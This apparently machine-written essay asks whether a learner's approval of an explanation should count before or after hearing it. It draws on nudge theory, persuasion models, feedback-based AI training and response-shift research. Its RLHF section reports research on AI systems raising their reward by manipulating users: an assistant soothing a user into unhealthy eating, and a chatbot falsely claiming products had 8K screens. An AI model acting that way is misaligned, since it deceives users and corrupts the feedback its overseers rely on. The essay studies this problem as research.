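# Approval of an explanation by the learner before and after hearing it

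## Which self's approval should count

An explanation is meant to change what the hearer thinks, as when a doctor tells a patient what a scan means or a chatbot tells a shopper which laptop to buy. This change makes explanations awkward to evaluate. A person cannot judge an explanation's content before hearing it. Afterwards she can, but she judges partly with ideas that the explanation gave her. If her approval before hearing it differs from her approval afterwards, someone has to decide which one counts.

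The explainer is the person or AI system that chooses and gives the explanation, and the learner is the person who hears it and judges whether it was good. The earlier self is the learner before hearing the explanation. A later self is the learner after hearing a given explanation, so there is one earlier self and a different possible later self for each explanation the explainer could give. *Approval before* is the earlier self's judgment on whether the explainer should give the explanation. *Approval after* is a later self's judgment on whether it was good that the explainer gave it.

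The legal scholar Cass Sunstein faced the same problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. He and Richard Thaler had proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein asks whether that means their judgment before or after the nudge. In his example, Mary is enrolled by default in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, likes it and keeps it. If the default had been an expensive plan with generous coverage, she would have liked and kept that one instead. Sunstein concludes that the criterion doesn't settle which default is better, so someone has to assess Mary's welfare directly. He thinks the criterion still rules out nudges that people end up disliking.

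Mary's two selves disagree about an insurance plan. Two people who have heard different explanations can disagree about what counts as a good reason, and then each may think the other's explanation did harm.

### Mara and the drug trial

In an invented case, Mara, who is not a scientist, wants to judge a drug trial that the drug's seller has shown her. The explainer can give her one of three explanations.

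From explanation T, she learns to check how the researchers assigned patients to the drug or the comparison group, and whether they counted the patients who dropped out. If the healthier patients got the drug, or if those who felt worse dropped out and weren't counted, the drug will look good whatever its real effect. From explanation S, she learns to judge a trial by the size of the reported effect, and the seller's trial passes that test. Explanation P is a pleasant summary of the trial that includes no method for judging it.

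Each version of Mara rates, out of 10, how good it is for her to get each of the three explanations. The earlier Mara relies on short descriptions of them. Each later Mara has heard one explanation in full and relies on descriptions of the other two.

| Who is rating | T | S | P | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Mara | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Mara after T | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Mara after S | 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
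| Mara after P | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

An explainer who goes by Mara's approval before the explanation needs only the top row, and gives P. An explainer who goes by her approval afterward asks each later Mara to rate the explanation she heard. They rate T 8, S 9 and P 6, so this explainer gives S.

That second procedure never uses the 2 that Mara after T gives to S, or the 3 that Mara after S gives to T. Both ratings are below 4, so each of these two versions of Mara would rather have heard nothing than what the other heard. Mara after P has no such objection, but only because P taught her nothing about judging trials and left her ratings unchanged.

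Asking both before and after the explanation does not help much here. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers this as a way to repair Sunstein and Thaler's test, which a nudge can otherwise pass by changing the person's values. But the earlier Mara prefers each of the three explanations to silence, and each later Mara prefers the one she heard to silence, so all three pass. Pettigrew takes the test to depend on what an idealised person would judge, someone who has all the relevant evidence and makes no errors of reasoning. An idealised Mara might reject S at once, but the table gives an ordinary Mara's ratings, which are the kind a company can collect.

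The choice of S over T also depends on comparing a 9 from one version of Mara with an 8 from another, as if both used the same scale. A philosopher might object to that comparison, though it is routine in training procedures that pool ratings.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call a problem normatively ambiguous when no way of behaving is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. Mara's problem is normatively ambiguous because two of the four Maras want P, one wants T and one wants S. They also point out that changing the story behind such a problem, without changing the mathematics, can reverse people's intuitions about it. If the column marked S had taught the checks on assignment and dropouts, and the column marked T had taught the rule about effect size, most readers would switch from T to S even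 with every number unchanged. Readers who know something about trials favour T because of a standard they already hold, which does not come from the ratings.

### When the learner's approval is the reward

Developers train conversational AI systems partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a system for replies that people rate highly. The raters have already read the reply when they score it, so their score is a form of approval given afterwards.

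Some researchers want to take the training signal from ordinary conversations instead of hired annotators. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues first examined more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Open praise made up only 1.25% of users' messages. Another 26.51% were renewed attempts at the same request that carried some feedback, and past the fifth turn that share rose to 83.15%. They then trained a small Llama model in two ways. In the first, the model rewrote a reply in response to the user's complaint, and training favoured the rewrite over the original. In the second, a language model summarised each user's past conversations as a written profile, and a reward model scored 64 candidate replies by how well they suited that profile. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that training a shopping agent on the corrections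 customers give during a dialogue makes it better at dealing with their concerns.

In all of these schemes the reply comes first and the reaction second, and the reply may have altered the person who reacts. Carroll and colleagues give this a notation. Let $\theta$ stand for the learner's cognitive state, meaning everything in her head that affects how she evaluates things, and let $R_\theta(a)$ be her evaluation of an action $a$ in that state (their full version also includes the situation before and after the action). Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps $R$ fixed. In their model the action can move $\theta$ as well. If an explanation $a$ takes Mara from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_a$, the two kinds of approval lead to two different choices:

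$$a_{\text{before}} = \arg\max_a R_{\theta_0}(a), \qquad a_{\text{after}} = \arg\max_a R_{\theta_a}(a)$$

For Mara these are P and S. In the right-hand expression, $a$ appears twice, once as the thing being evaluated and once as a cause of the evaluator's state. A system can therefore raise its score by explaining better or by moving the learner to a state from which the explanation looks better, and the score is the same in either case. This can happen without any intention to mislead, as long as training favours whatever scored well.

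In their example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

There is little evidence on whether people's ratings would reveal such influence, and it is mixed. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI tried to change how participants ranked a set of options by using a sequence of established persuasive techniques. One was criteria framing, which, judging by its name, closely resembles explanation S. Without personalisation, 26.7% of participants reconsidered their rankings. Personalising the messages added no new evidence but increased the AI's influence. Participants whose messages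 were fitted to their context reported feeling more influenced, but their other evaluations of the AI showed no detectable change. Because the AI used the techniques together, the results do not isolate the effect of criteria framing.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, some participants used a more sycophantic chatbot, and all participants rated how useful and enjoyable the conversation was and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a future task. If anything, people liked the more sycophantic one less, though the differences were small. So approval after an explanation is not simply a response to flattery. But S teaches Mara a test she can use, without flattering her, and she is grateful for it.

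Return visits are no better as evidence. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) observes that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. If Mara asks for the effect sizes of five more trials after S, her record will look like that of someone who has always cared about effect sizes.

An explainer cannot obey a rule that forbids it to influence its judge at all. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on AI alignment, rejects the idea of an AI that supplies information but has no stake in what the listener ends up wanting. It argues that nobody can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands, and that beliefs and desires are entangled. *How much can value learning be disentangled* argues that an honest explainer simplifies, leaves things out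 and stresses what will help, and that a clever manipulator does the same. Rewarding the AI for the learner's understanding would still mean rewarding it for producing a particular state of mind. A commenter there replies that teachers measure understanding well enough, which is a fair objection for school mathematics but a weaker one where people dispute the standard itself. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or corrupts the learner's judgment, but people still disagree about where it begins.

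### Beliefs, concepts and standards

An explanation can change what Mara believes about the facts, for instance that a fifth of the patients dropped out. It can give her a concept, such as random assignment, that lets her ask a question she couldn't have asked before. It can also change her standards, the tests and values she uses to judge explanations. T probably does all three. S mainly gives her a new standard, and P adds a few beliefs.

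These changes affect her approval differently. If only her beliefs have changed, the earlier and later Mara still agree on what would make an explanation good, so checking the facts could in principle settle a disagreement between them. A new concept lets her consider something she previously could not approve or refuse, but she need not give it any weight. A new standard directly changes her verdicts, including her verdict on the explanation that supplied the standard.

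Learning something true can leave a learner worse off. A commenter on *How much can value learning be disentangled* gives an example with two gambling machines. A player thinks machine A pays 1 on average and machine B pays 2. The true averages are 1/2 and 2/3, so she overestimates both but ranks them correctly, and she plays B. Then someone shows her a long run of genuine results from B. She correctly learns that B pays about 2/3, but she still believes that A pays 1, so she switches to A, which costs her an average of 1/6 per play. She may well thank the person who showed her the results, even though she now makes a worse choice.

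A rating alone does not show which kind of change produced it. Carroll and colleagues speak of cognitive states instead of preferences because current methods of learning from human feedback pick up a person's beliefs, moods, hunger and biases along with their values. They think a change of belief alone should generally not count as a change in what someone wants, but that any attempt to separate the two requires taking a position on normative questions.

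Asking about a preference can also help to change it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into layers that can conflict (passing wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values) and reviews evidence that people often form a preference at the moment someone asks for it. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate. Mara starts to learn S from a feedback form with the question "How impressive did you find the effect?" In the extreme case, an explanation may change what she cares about in her life as well as how she reads trials, which comes close to what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience.

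### Approval of what, and when

An explainer can ask for the learner's approval in more than one way, both before and after the explanation. Beforehand, the explainer can describe the content and ask whether Mara wants it, for example whether she would like to learn to check how researchers assigned their patients. Or the explainer can ask only about the teacher or the method, for example whether she would like a lesson from a statistician who has no stake in the drug. Her answers to these questions can differ. Mara rates T and S equally by their descriptions, but she might still refuse S if she learned that the seller wrote it.

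After the explanation, the explainer can immediately ask the learner whether she approves of its content, or wait until she knows its consequences. Her answer may also depend on what she is asked to approve. Pettigrew notes that a person who wants to make her own mistakes may be glad of a choice but not glad that somebody nudged her into it.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots trained on ratings given straight after a conversation with chatbots trained on ratings given after the judge had seen a simulated outcome. The chatbots advised simulated customers, in one setting on a choice among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A customer's true score was 0 if she bought nothing, −1 if she bought a product that failed her requirement, and otherwise the cheapest suitable price divided by the price she paid. With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction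 rose during training while their true score fell below zero. One such chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the products had one, when none did. With ratings given after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and true score rose together. The chatbots were small by current standards, and another language model played both the customers and the judge, but an online study with real people also favoured the chatbots trained on the later ratings.

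That is good evidence for waiting when the problem is a false belief. The customer wants an 8K screen both before and after the conversation, and the mathematics in *RLHS* holds her preferences fixed throughout. She can find out whether the screen is 8K once she opens the box. Mara's outcome is harder to judge. Suppose that after S she buys the drug, takes it and recovers. She might have recovered anyway. To see why her recovery proves little, she would have to ask what happened to similar patients who did not take the drug, and T teaches that sort of question but S does not.

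## What the learner can judge before hearing the explanation

If the explainer asks Mara before she hears anything, no explanation has yet changed her standards. But she has to rate three explanations from short descriptions, and she gives T and S both a 5. Two old arguments, one from philosophy and one from economics, suggest that she can't do much better.

### Judging an answer one does not have

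In Plato's *Meno* (80d–e), Socrates and Meno are trying to work out what virtue is. Meno asks how Socrates can search for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which a person can't search for what he knows, because he already has it, or for what he doesn't know, because he doesn't know what to look for.

Socrates responds by questioning an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry. The boy has to find the side of a square with twice the area of one that measures two feet by two. He tries four feet, which gives sixteen square feet instead of eight, and then three feet, which gives nine. Socrates then draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy sees that a square built on it has the right area. Socrates thinks this shows that the soul remembers things from before birth. Even if it doesn't,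 the boy could test an answer before he knew the right one, because he knew the area had to be eight square feet and he could count.

Mara has such a test for some facts. If she wants to know how many patients dropped out, she knows the answer is a number and roughly where to look for it. For a method of judging trials, she has only a loose description, such as "a good way to tell whether a drug works". Both T and S fit that description, and she has no test comparable to counting squares.

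The economist Kenneth Arrow described a related problem in the market for inventions in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer doesn't know what information is worth until she has it, and then she no longer needs to buy it. Patents help because they let an inventor disclose an invention and still charge for its use. They wouldn't help Mara, because her problem isn't the price. If the explainer showed her all of S so that she could decide whether to hear it, she would already have heard it.

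Once Arrow's buyer has seen the information, he knows what it is worth. A manufacturer who has seen the recipe for a cheaper dye can work out the savings using the same accounts as before. But after S, Mara judges it partly by what she learned from it. Disclosure therefore solves the valuation problem only when it leaves the buyer's way of valuing things unchanged, or when someone can inspect the information and then forget it, as a copy of an AI system might. L. A. Paul argues that no advance description of some experiences would be enough, while the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can reasonably work towards values they only partly grasp.

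### How well people value information in advance

Atir, Wald and Epley (2022), in *Talking with strangers is surprisingly informative*, asked people how much they expected to learn from a ten-minute conversation with a stranger, and afterwards asked how much they had learned. In one of their seven experiments, 198 people, nearly all students, gave an average rating of 4.66 on a nine-point scale before the conversation and 6.12 after it. The gap was about the same whether or not the experimenters had told them to try to learn something. Such guesses probably affect whether people start a conversation, since those who expected to learn less also said they were less likely to start one.

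The gap mostly disappeared when people could imagine what they would learn. Participants who spent the ten minutes surfing the web learned about as much as they had expected, and people who talked to a friend, spouse or relative showed no significant gap either. Atir and colleagues think that people find it hard to imagine what a stranger will teach them, and that they take this difficulty as a sign that they won't learn much. If that is right, the earlier self will most underrate explanations that would teach her something she couldn't have thought of, such as T. Commuters on London trains, however, did not significantly underestimate what they would learn, perhaps because many of their conversations lasted only a few minutes.

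The ratings people gave afterwards are weak evidence for Mara's purposes, because someone who had just learned a bad rule would also report learning a lot. To check that people weren't merely being polite, Atir and colleagues took participants' written accounts of what they expected to learn and what they had learned, and edited them so that raters couldn't tell which was which. The raters saw more learning in the accounts from after the conversation (5.67 against 4.39). This is decent evidence that people learned more than they had expected, but it doesn't show that what they learned was true or improved their judgment. After S, for example, Mara could write a very concrete account of effect sizes even if her judgment hadn't improved.

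Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, measured what people would pay for an explanation of an AI system's prediction. In the experiment, reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants predicted whether a loan applicant had repaid, knowing that an AI had labelled the applicant high risk. They could buy a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label. In the trial's registration, *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), Chan planned for 1,000 participants and chose a standard bidding method. Participants name the most they would pay, and a computer draws a random price. They buy at that price if it is no higher than their bid, so their best strategy is to bid what the explanation is worth to them.

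Participants bid twice. Before the second bid, they read a private note saying the applicant had spent a two-year gap in employment on an accredited training programme. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant the person had lost a job. So if the gap was the main reason for the label, the label was probably wrong.

This makes the explanation worth more after the note than before it. Beforehand, a participant has little reason to doubt the label whichever feature the explanation names. To see the value afterwards, suppose (with invented numbers) that there is a 40% chance that the gap drove the label. If it did, the applicant repays with probability 0.8, and if it didn't, with probability 0.1. A participant who has read the note but not the explanation should predict default. One who has both should predict repayment if the gap drove the label and default otherwise. Their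 chances of being right are:

$$\text{note only: } 0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.62$$

$$\text{note and explanation: } 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.86$$

With a one-dollar bonus for a correct prediction, the explanation would be worth 24 cents.

According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, the actual participants' bids instead fell by 25.6% after the note. Bids rose, by 23.7%, only when participants had taken a short tutorial on how the note and the explanation fit together. Because the note always came second, fading interest may account for some of the fall, but it wouldn't explain why the tutorial reversed it. Perhaps participants felt that the note had already explained the gap.

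In one way, this is stronger evidence against relying on approval before hearing an explanation than the conversation experiments are. Participants misjudged what they were buying even though they knew what kind of thing it was and it contained no new concept or standard. The tutorial corrected the error, which is encouraging, but it was itself an explanation. Participants could check its logic by working through two cases. A short lesson from a seller on why effect sizes matter would probably raise Mara's advance rating of S too.

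People can value an explanation highly but be willing to pay little for it. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) found that rejected applicants strongly wanted explanations, but only 25% said they would pay more than 20 Australian dollars for their ideal one. One person who offered 10 dollars wrote that recruiters owed applicants the courtesy of a reply, which suggests that this person thought the explanation should be free.

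In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), players paid an average of 1.774 game coins for AI advice with explanations and 1.005 for advice without them. But they named their price on day 14, when the advice stopped being free and they had already used it, so their bids are closer to approval after hearing an explanation than to approval before.

### Choosing not to know

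People also turn down information because they can foresee how it would affect them. *Cassandra's Regret* (Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, 2017) reports face-to-face interviews with 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, chosen to match each country's population. The interviewers asked whether people would want to know the answers to ten questions. In Germany, 89.5% did not want to know when their partner would die, and 86.5% did not want to know on their wedding day whether the marriage would end in divorce. Many people also turned down information about pleasant subjects. If they were watching a recorded World Cup match, 76.9% would not want a friend to tell them the result. Only about 1% in either country wanted every answer.

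Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain this by anticipated regret. Let $v_j$ be how much better or worse a person expects to feel if she learns that outcome $j$ is true, compared with not knowing. In their theory, she considers only the outcome with the largest $|v_j|$. If that $v_j$ is positive, she wants to know. In their example, a 50-year-old thinking about the date of her death assigns −50 to learning that she will die early, 0 to an average lifespan and +20 to a long one. She prefers not to know because −50 has the largest absolute value, however unlikely an early death may be. Their evidence is indirect. People who avoided risk when choosing between a sure gain and a gamble were also more likely to prefer ignorance, by an average of 4 percentage points over the ten questions.

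The interviews were about imagined choices, and people might act differently when the choice is real. But *Uncertainty about paternity* describes a real case. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, kept files on citizens, and from 1991 people could read their own. By one estimate, more than half of the people who believed they had a file never looked at it.

So a refusal in advance can be well informed. Someone who doesn't want to know when she will die understands what she is refusing. But people could already ask all ten questions. The earlier Mara can't decide to stay ignorant about dropouts if it has never occurred to her that dropouts matter. These results are about refusing facts, and they are little evidence of how people would treat an explanation that introduces a new concept or standard.

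Refusing an explanation was less innocent in Chan's main experiment, because the explanation could reveal that race or gender had influenced the AI's prediction. The experiment had 2,512 participants, according to *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026). They decided how to allocate real $10,000 loans between pairs of unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had classed as low risk and the other as high risk. Roughly 80% chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations.

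Some participants earned a fixed bonus, while others earned one only if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, reports that those whose bonus depended on repayment were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid explanations. The difference nearly vanished when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' demographic ones, so participants weren't simply avoiding extra reading. They seem to have guessed what they might feel obliged to do after reading the explanation. When explanations did show that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards an equal split. An explainer who relied on approval beforehand would have let those who avoided the explanation keep their bonus without feeling guilty.

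### When the earlier self blocks correction

Such a person could defend herself with an argument that Saul Kripke presented in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972. Gilbert Harman published a version in his book *Thought* (1973). Let $p$ be the claim that the drug works, and suppose that Mara knows $p$.

1. Mara knows that $p$.
2. If $p$ is true, any evidence against $p$ is evidence against something true, so it is misleading.
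3. Mara can follow step 2, so she knows that any evidence against $p$ is misleading.
4. She may disregard evidence that she knows is misleading.
5. So she may disregard any evidence against $p$ that she meets in future.

Philosophers call this argument the dogmatism paradox because its conclusion lets anyone who knows something stop listening to people who dispute it, even though each step seems reasonable. For example, a juror who knows that a witness is lying shouldn't give his testimony any weight.

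Harman replied that new evidence can destroy the knowledge that the argument starts from. Mara may know $p$ today because of the evidence she has. Tomorrow a statistician tells her that a fifth of the patients dropped out and that nobody counted them. Her evidence may then no longer be good enough for her to know $p$. If she doesn't know $p$, she doesn't know that the statistician's evidence is misleading either, so she can't use step 4 to justify ignoring it. This can happen even if the drug works and the statistician has made a mistake.

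Harman's reply covers evidence that Mara has already heard, so it helps less with an explanation she hasn't heard yet. Kripke's version of the problem includes a person who, while she still knows $p$, resolves to avoid the evidence because hearing it could make her lose that knowledge. An earlier self who turns down an explanation is doing the same thing. The resolution isn't always foolish, and Kripke admitted to ignoring a defence of astrology that he didn't know how to refute.

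Mara can't tell by introspection whether she knows that the drug works or is only sure that it does. Letting her earlier self veto the content of an explanation can therefore protect her mistakes as easily as her knowledge. If the drug is useless but she is sure it works, she will find steps 2 to 5 just as convincing, and by refusing to hear the statistician she gives up a good chance of finding out that she is wrong.

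Mara can also be in this position more than once, because after hearing S she is the earlier self for the next explanation. She would now rather hear nothing than T, so an explainer who relies on her approval beforehand will never teach her about dropouts.

### Approving the source and the method

Before hearing the explanation, the learner can judge a good deal about who will explain and how. People choose surgeons on this basis, even though they can't judge the surgery. Several facts about the explainer and the method might distinguish T from S for Mara.

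The most useful thing to know before hearing the explanations is probably who wrote each one. Suppose the seller wrote S, and a statistician with no stake in the drug wrote T. Mara already understands what it means to have something to sell. Knowing who wrote each explanation doesn't settle which is better, because a seller with an excellent trial would happily teach T, and a disinterested teacher might sincerely believe in S. So she should also ask whether the explainer chose the test before seeing how the trial would do on it. A seller who has seen a large effect and a lot of missing patients has an obvious reason to teach S. If he had to publish his test before the trial began, he could not have chosen it to suit the results. Mara can follow this reasoning without understanding either test.

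Mara can also ask about each method's record. Suppose somebody applied both methods to fifty old trials and then looked up what happened when other researchers repeated them. If the results that passed S often failed to reappear and those that passed T usually held up, Mara would have a reason to prefer T before she understood why it worked. But it is hard to decide what counts as holding up. A repeat trial that loses its sickest patients in the same way may report the same large effect. Mara could insist on a plainer outcome, such as how many patients were alive after five years, but somebody would still have to decide whether to count the patients who dropped out. She would learn to ask about those patients from T, which she hasn't heard yet.

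Conditions on how the explainer behaves are easier to set but distinguish the two explanations less well. Mara can ask to be told when the method fails, ask for time to take it to somebody else, and rule out discounts that expire tonight. If the seller refuses, she has learned something about S, but a careful seller will agree to all of these conditions. Limiting the topic doesn't help here because both explanations are about judging trials, though it would matter if the seller's lesson drifted into how frightened she should be of her illness. One advantage of these conditions over a rating is that Mara can check later whether the explainer kept to them, and being grateful for the explanation doesn't change the answer.

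She might also prefer an explanation whose effects she can undo. She can't unhear an explanation, so T looks no better than S in this respect, but she can keep her actions reversible by deciding now to wait a week before buying the drug. She can also decide now to listen to one critic of whatever she has learned, even if by then she no longer wants to.

Suppose Mara learns that the seller wrote S after seeing the trial's results, and lowers her rating of S from 5 to 3. She rates no explanation at 4, so an explainer that goes by her approval beforehand would no longer consider S. It would still choose P, which she rates 6, over T, which she rates 5. P may come from an honest source with a good record and break none of her conditions, because a pleasant summary contains little to object to. Approval of source and method therefore works better for ruling out explanations than for ranking the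 rest. Mara would rate T above P only if she asked what each would enable her to do afterwards and cared about the answer.

Judging sources can also become a way of blocking correction. If Mara distrusts every statistician who criticises the drug because she assumes any critic must be biased, she is using her belief about the drug to decide who may challenge it. She can check for this by asking whether she would trust the same statistician, with the same record and employer, if he had praised the drug.

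## How an explanation changes the standards used to approve it

After hearing S, Mara rates it 9 because it has given her a new standard. But a learner can approve of a bad explanation without changing her standards, if it has misled her about the facts or she overestimates how much she has learned. Most experiments on explanations have measured beliefs and decisions. The best evidence of changed standards comes from the evaluation of training courses.

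### Interpretations made to fit

An explainer can mislead someone without stating a false fact. An estate agent who tells buyers that houses in an area cost a lot because of the schools is interpreting prices the buyers already know. In *Using Models to Persuade*, the economists Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) developed a theory of this kind of persuasion. They call the person who hears the interpretation the receiver. In their theory, a model specifies how likely each possible set of data would be in each state of the world.

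The receiver starts with prior beliefs $\mu_0$ about the state of the world and a default model $d$ for reading the data. The persuader looks at the data $h$ and then proposes another model, $m$. The receiver adopts it if

$$\Pr(h \mid m, \mu_0) \ge \Pr(h \mid d, \mu_0)$$

The receiver adopts the proposed model if it makes the data she has seen at least as likely as her own model does. The probability of the data under each model is averaged over the states she thinks possible.

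Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to know $\theta$, the chance that the sixth will succeed, and before seeing the record he thinks every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose that in fact the same $\theta$ governs all the startups. The chance of two failures followed by three successes is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\,\theta^3\,d\theta = \frac{1}{60} \approx 1.7\%$$

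A persuader who wants the investor's money says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. This model has one value of $\theta$ for the failures and a fresh one for the successes:

$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\,d\theta \times \int_0^1 \theta^3\,d\theta = \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{12} \approx 8.3\%$$

The record is five times as likely under the false model as under the true one, so the investor adopts the false model. If only the last $K$ startups count and $S$ of them succeeded, his forecast of the next one's chance of success is $(S+1)/(K+2)$. This forecast rises from 4/7 (57%) to 4/5 (80%).

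The persuader could have put the break somewhere else, and the same calculation shows how each choice would have done.

| Startups that count | Probability of the record | Forecast for the sixth |
|---|---|---|
| All five (the truth) | 1.7% | 57% |
| Last four | 2.5% | 67% |
| Last three | 8.3% | 80% |
| Last two | 2.8% | 75% |
| Last one | 1.7% | 67% |

With this record, every false model fits at least as well as the truth and gives a more optimistic forecast. The persuader has an advantage because he has seen the record and can put the break wherever the luck happened to change. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that if the investor would consider any model, not only those with a break, the persuader could raise the investor's forecast to 99%.

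The same condition also limits what a persuader can do. In another of their examples, Pat thinks that 20% of investment funds are good, and that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones will have had high returns last year. He will invest in a fund only if he thinks the probability that it is good is at least 50%. A broker shows him a fund that had high returns. On Pat's view, the chance of seeing high returns was 35% ($0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8 \times 0.25$), and the fund is good with probability 0.15/0.35, or 43%, so he would not invest. If the broker claims that high returns prove a fund is good, the chance of seeing them was at most 20%, the share of funds that are good. That claim fits the high returns worse than Pat's own view does, so he rejects it. The broker can persuade him with a weaker claim, that all good funds and 18.75% of bad ones have high returns. This also gives a 35% chance of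 high returns, so it fits as well as Pat's view, but it makes the fund good with probability 0.2/0.35, or 57%, and he invests.

In general, no model that passes the test can raise the probability of a state above

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{state})}{\Pr(h \mid d, \mu_0)}$$

If Pat had thought that only 10% of funds were good, the limit would have been 0.10/0.30, or 33%, and the broker could not have persuaded him with these returns. A person is harder to persuade when she already has a better explanation for what she sees.

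Mara can hardly explain what she sees. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe a special case in which a patient would ignore her test results without a doctor to interpret them, so she finds any interpretation better than her own. Someone in this position is the easiest to mislead and most needs an explanation. In their online appendix, they split the effect of persuasion on the receiver into what she would gain by moving from her default to the true model and what she loses because the persuader chose a different model. If the gain is larger than the loss, she is better off than if she had heard nothing, though worse off than if she had heard the truth. Her thanks would be sincere, but the explainer could learn from them only how the explanation compared with saying nothing.

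The theory assumes that receivers cannot come up with their own models, don't discount a model because a biased person proposed it, and don't account for the persuader having seen the data first. These are strong assumptions, but the main results still hold in versions with more suspicious receivers. The last assumption is relevant to the idea that the seller should publish his test before the trial begins. Aina studies a persuader who doesn't know what the receiver will observe but can offer her several models in advance. Such a seller might publish one test based on effect size and another based on how patients said they felt, hoping that one would suit whatever happened, so Mara would have to insist on a single test.

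Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory with people playing advisers and investors. Both saw ten years of successes and failures at an invented company and knew that its chief executive had changed once. The investor had to estimate the chance of success under the current executive. The adviser sent the investor a story consisting of three numbers: the chance of success under each executive and the year of the change. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low and some if it was accurate, and the investor didn't know which kind he had. In one illustration, the executive really changed in year 6 and the chance of success fell from 0.66 to 0.5. An adviser who wanted a high estimate could say that the change came in year 3 and that the chance rose from 0.33 to 0.72.

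Investors whose advisers had an interest in misleading them ended up further from the truth than those whose advisers wanted accuracy. When Barron and Fries themselves varied how well stories fitted the record, investors were more likely to believe the ones that fitted better. When investors had to choose between the true process and an adviser's story, they chose the story 49% of the time, about as often as they would have by chance.

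Barron and Fries also tried telling investors what the adviser stood to gain, nudging them, and giving them private information, but none of these brought the average investor closer to the truth. This is discouraging for Mara, who planned to rely on knowing who wrote S. She is somewhat better placed than the investors, because she can ask about a method's record on other trials, while they had only ten data points and a story. In *Narrative Persuasion 3*, Barron and Fries (2025) registered a follow-up in which some investors also state their beliefs before the advice arrives, which should show how far each of those investors' beliefs move.

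The investor wants an accurate forecast and favours the story that fits, both before and after he hears the adviser. His standard hasn't changed, but his approval is unreliable because the adviser built the story to fit.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's closest case to S is the stock analysts of the late 1990s. When technology companies looked weak on the usual financial measures, analysts turned to others, such as page views. One 1998 report on Yahoo listed growth in page views ahead of revenue and profit margins. An investor who learned to look at page views first had learned something much like S. But if he thought page views predicted profits, he had only acquired a belief that later profits could refute. His standard would have changed if he had come to think that page views made a company good whatever it earned.

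### Courses that move the scale

The evidence of changed standards begins with George Howard and colleagues' evaluation of an Air Force workshop meant to make people less dogmatic, the first of five studies they published in 1979. *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007) summarises the study. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the workshop than before it. The researchers interviewed them and found that the workshop had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been in the first place.

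Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, describes the problem as a change in a person's "evaluation standard" for whatever the questionnaire measures. Randomisation doesn't remove this problem, because if only the people who take the course change their standard, their ratings are no longer on the same scale as the control group's.

Howard and his colleagues responded with the retrospective pretest. After the course, participants rate themselves both as they are now and as they now think they were before it. Suppose a manager rates her listening skills 7 out of 10 before a course and 6 after it, but now gives her earlier self a 3. The ordinary comparison, $6 - 7 = -1$, suggests that the course made her a slightly worse listener, but the retrospective one, $6 - 3 = 3$, suggests a large improvement. The difference between her two ratings of her earlier self, $7 - 3 = 4$, is a rough sign of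 how much her scale has moved.

When the researchers repeated the workshop, they split the participants into two groups. One group rated their dogmatism before and after the workshop and reported no change. The other group waited until afterwards to rate both their earlier and their present dogmatism, and 71% of them reported becoming less dogmatic. The two groups' ratings of their present dogmatism did not differ significantly, so the difference in reported change came from how they rated their dogmatism before the workshop.

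Self-ratings alone can't show which group was right, so later studies added outside measures. In one, researchers randomly assigned women to a control group or to training in skills stereotyped as masculine, and coded how the women responded to eight recorded situations before and after the training period. Only the trained women changed their ratings of their earlier selves. Improvement measured from these retrospective ratings also matched the coded responses better than improvement measured from the original ratings. A year later, the women's view of their starting point was still closer to the retrospective rating on most scales.

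Another study followed students through a semester-long course in helping skills. The students interviewed volunteer clients before and after the course, and judges who rated the interviews saw an improvement. The students also saw an improvement when they looked back and compared themselves with their earlier selves, but the self-ratings they gave before and after the course showed no overall effect. The students recalled their original ratings almost exactly when the researchers asked, but no longer agreed with them.

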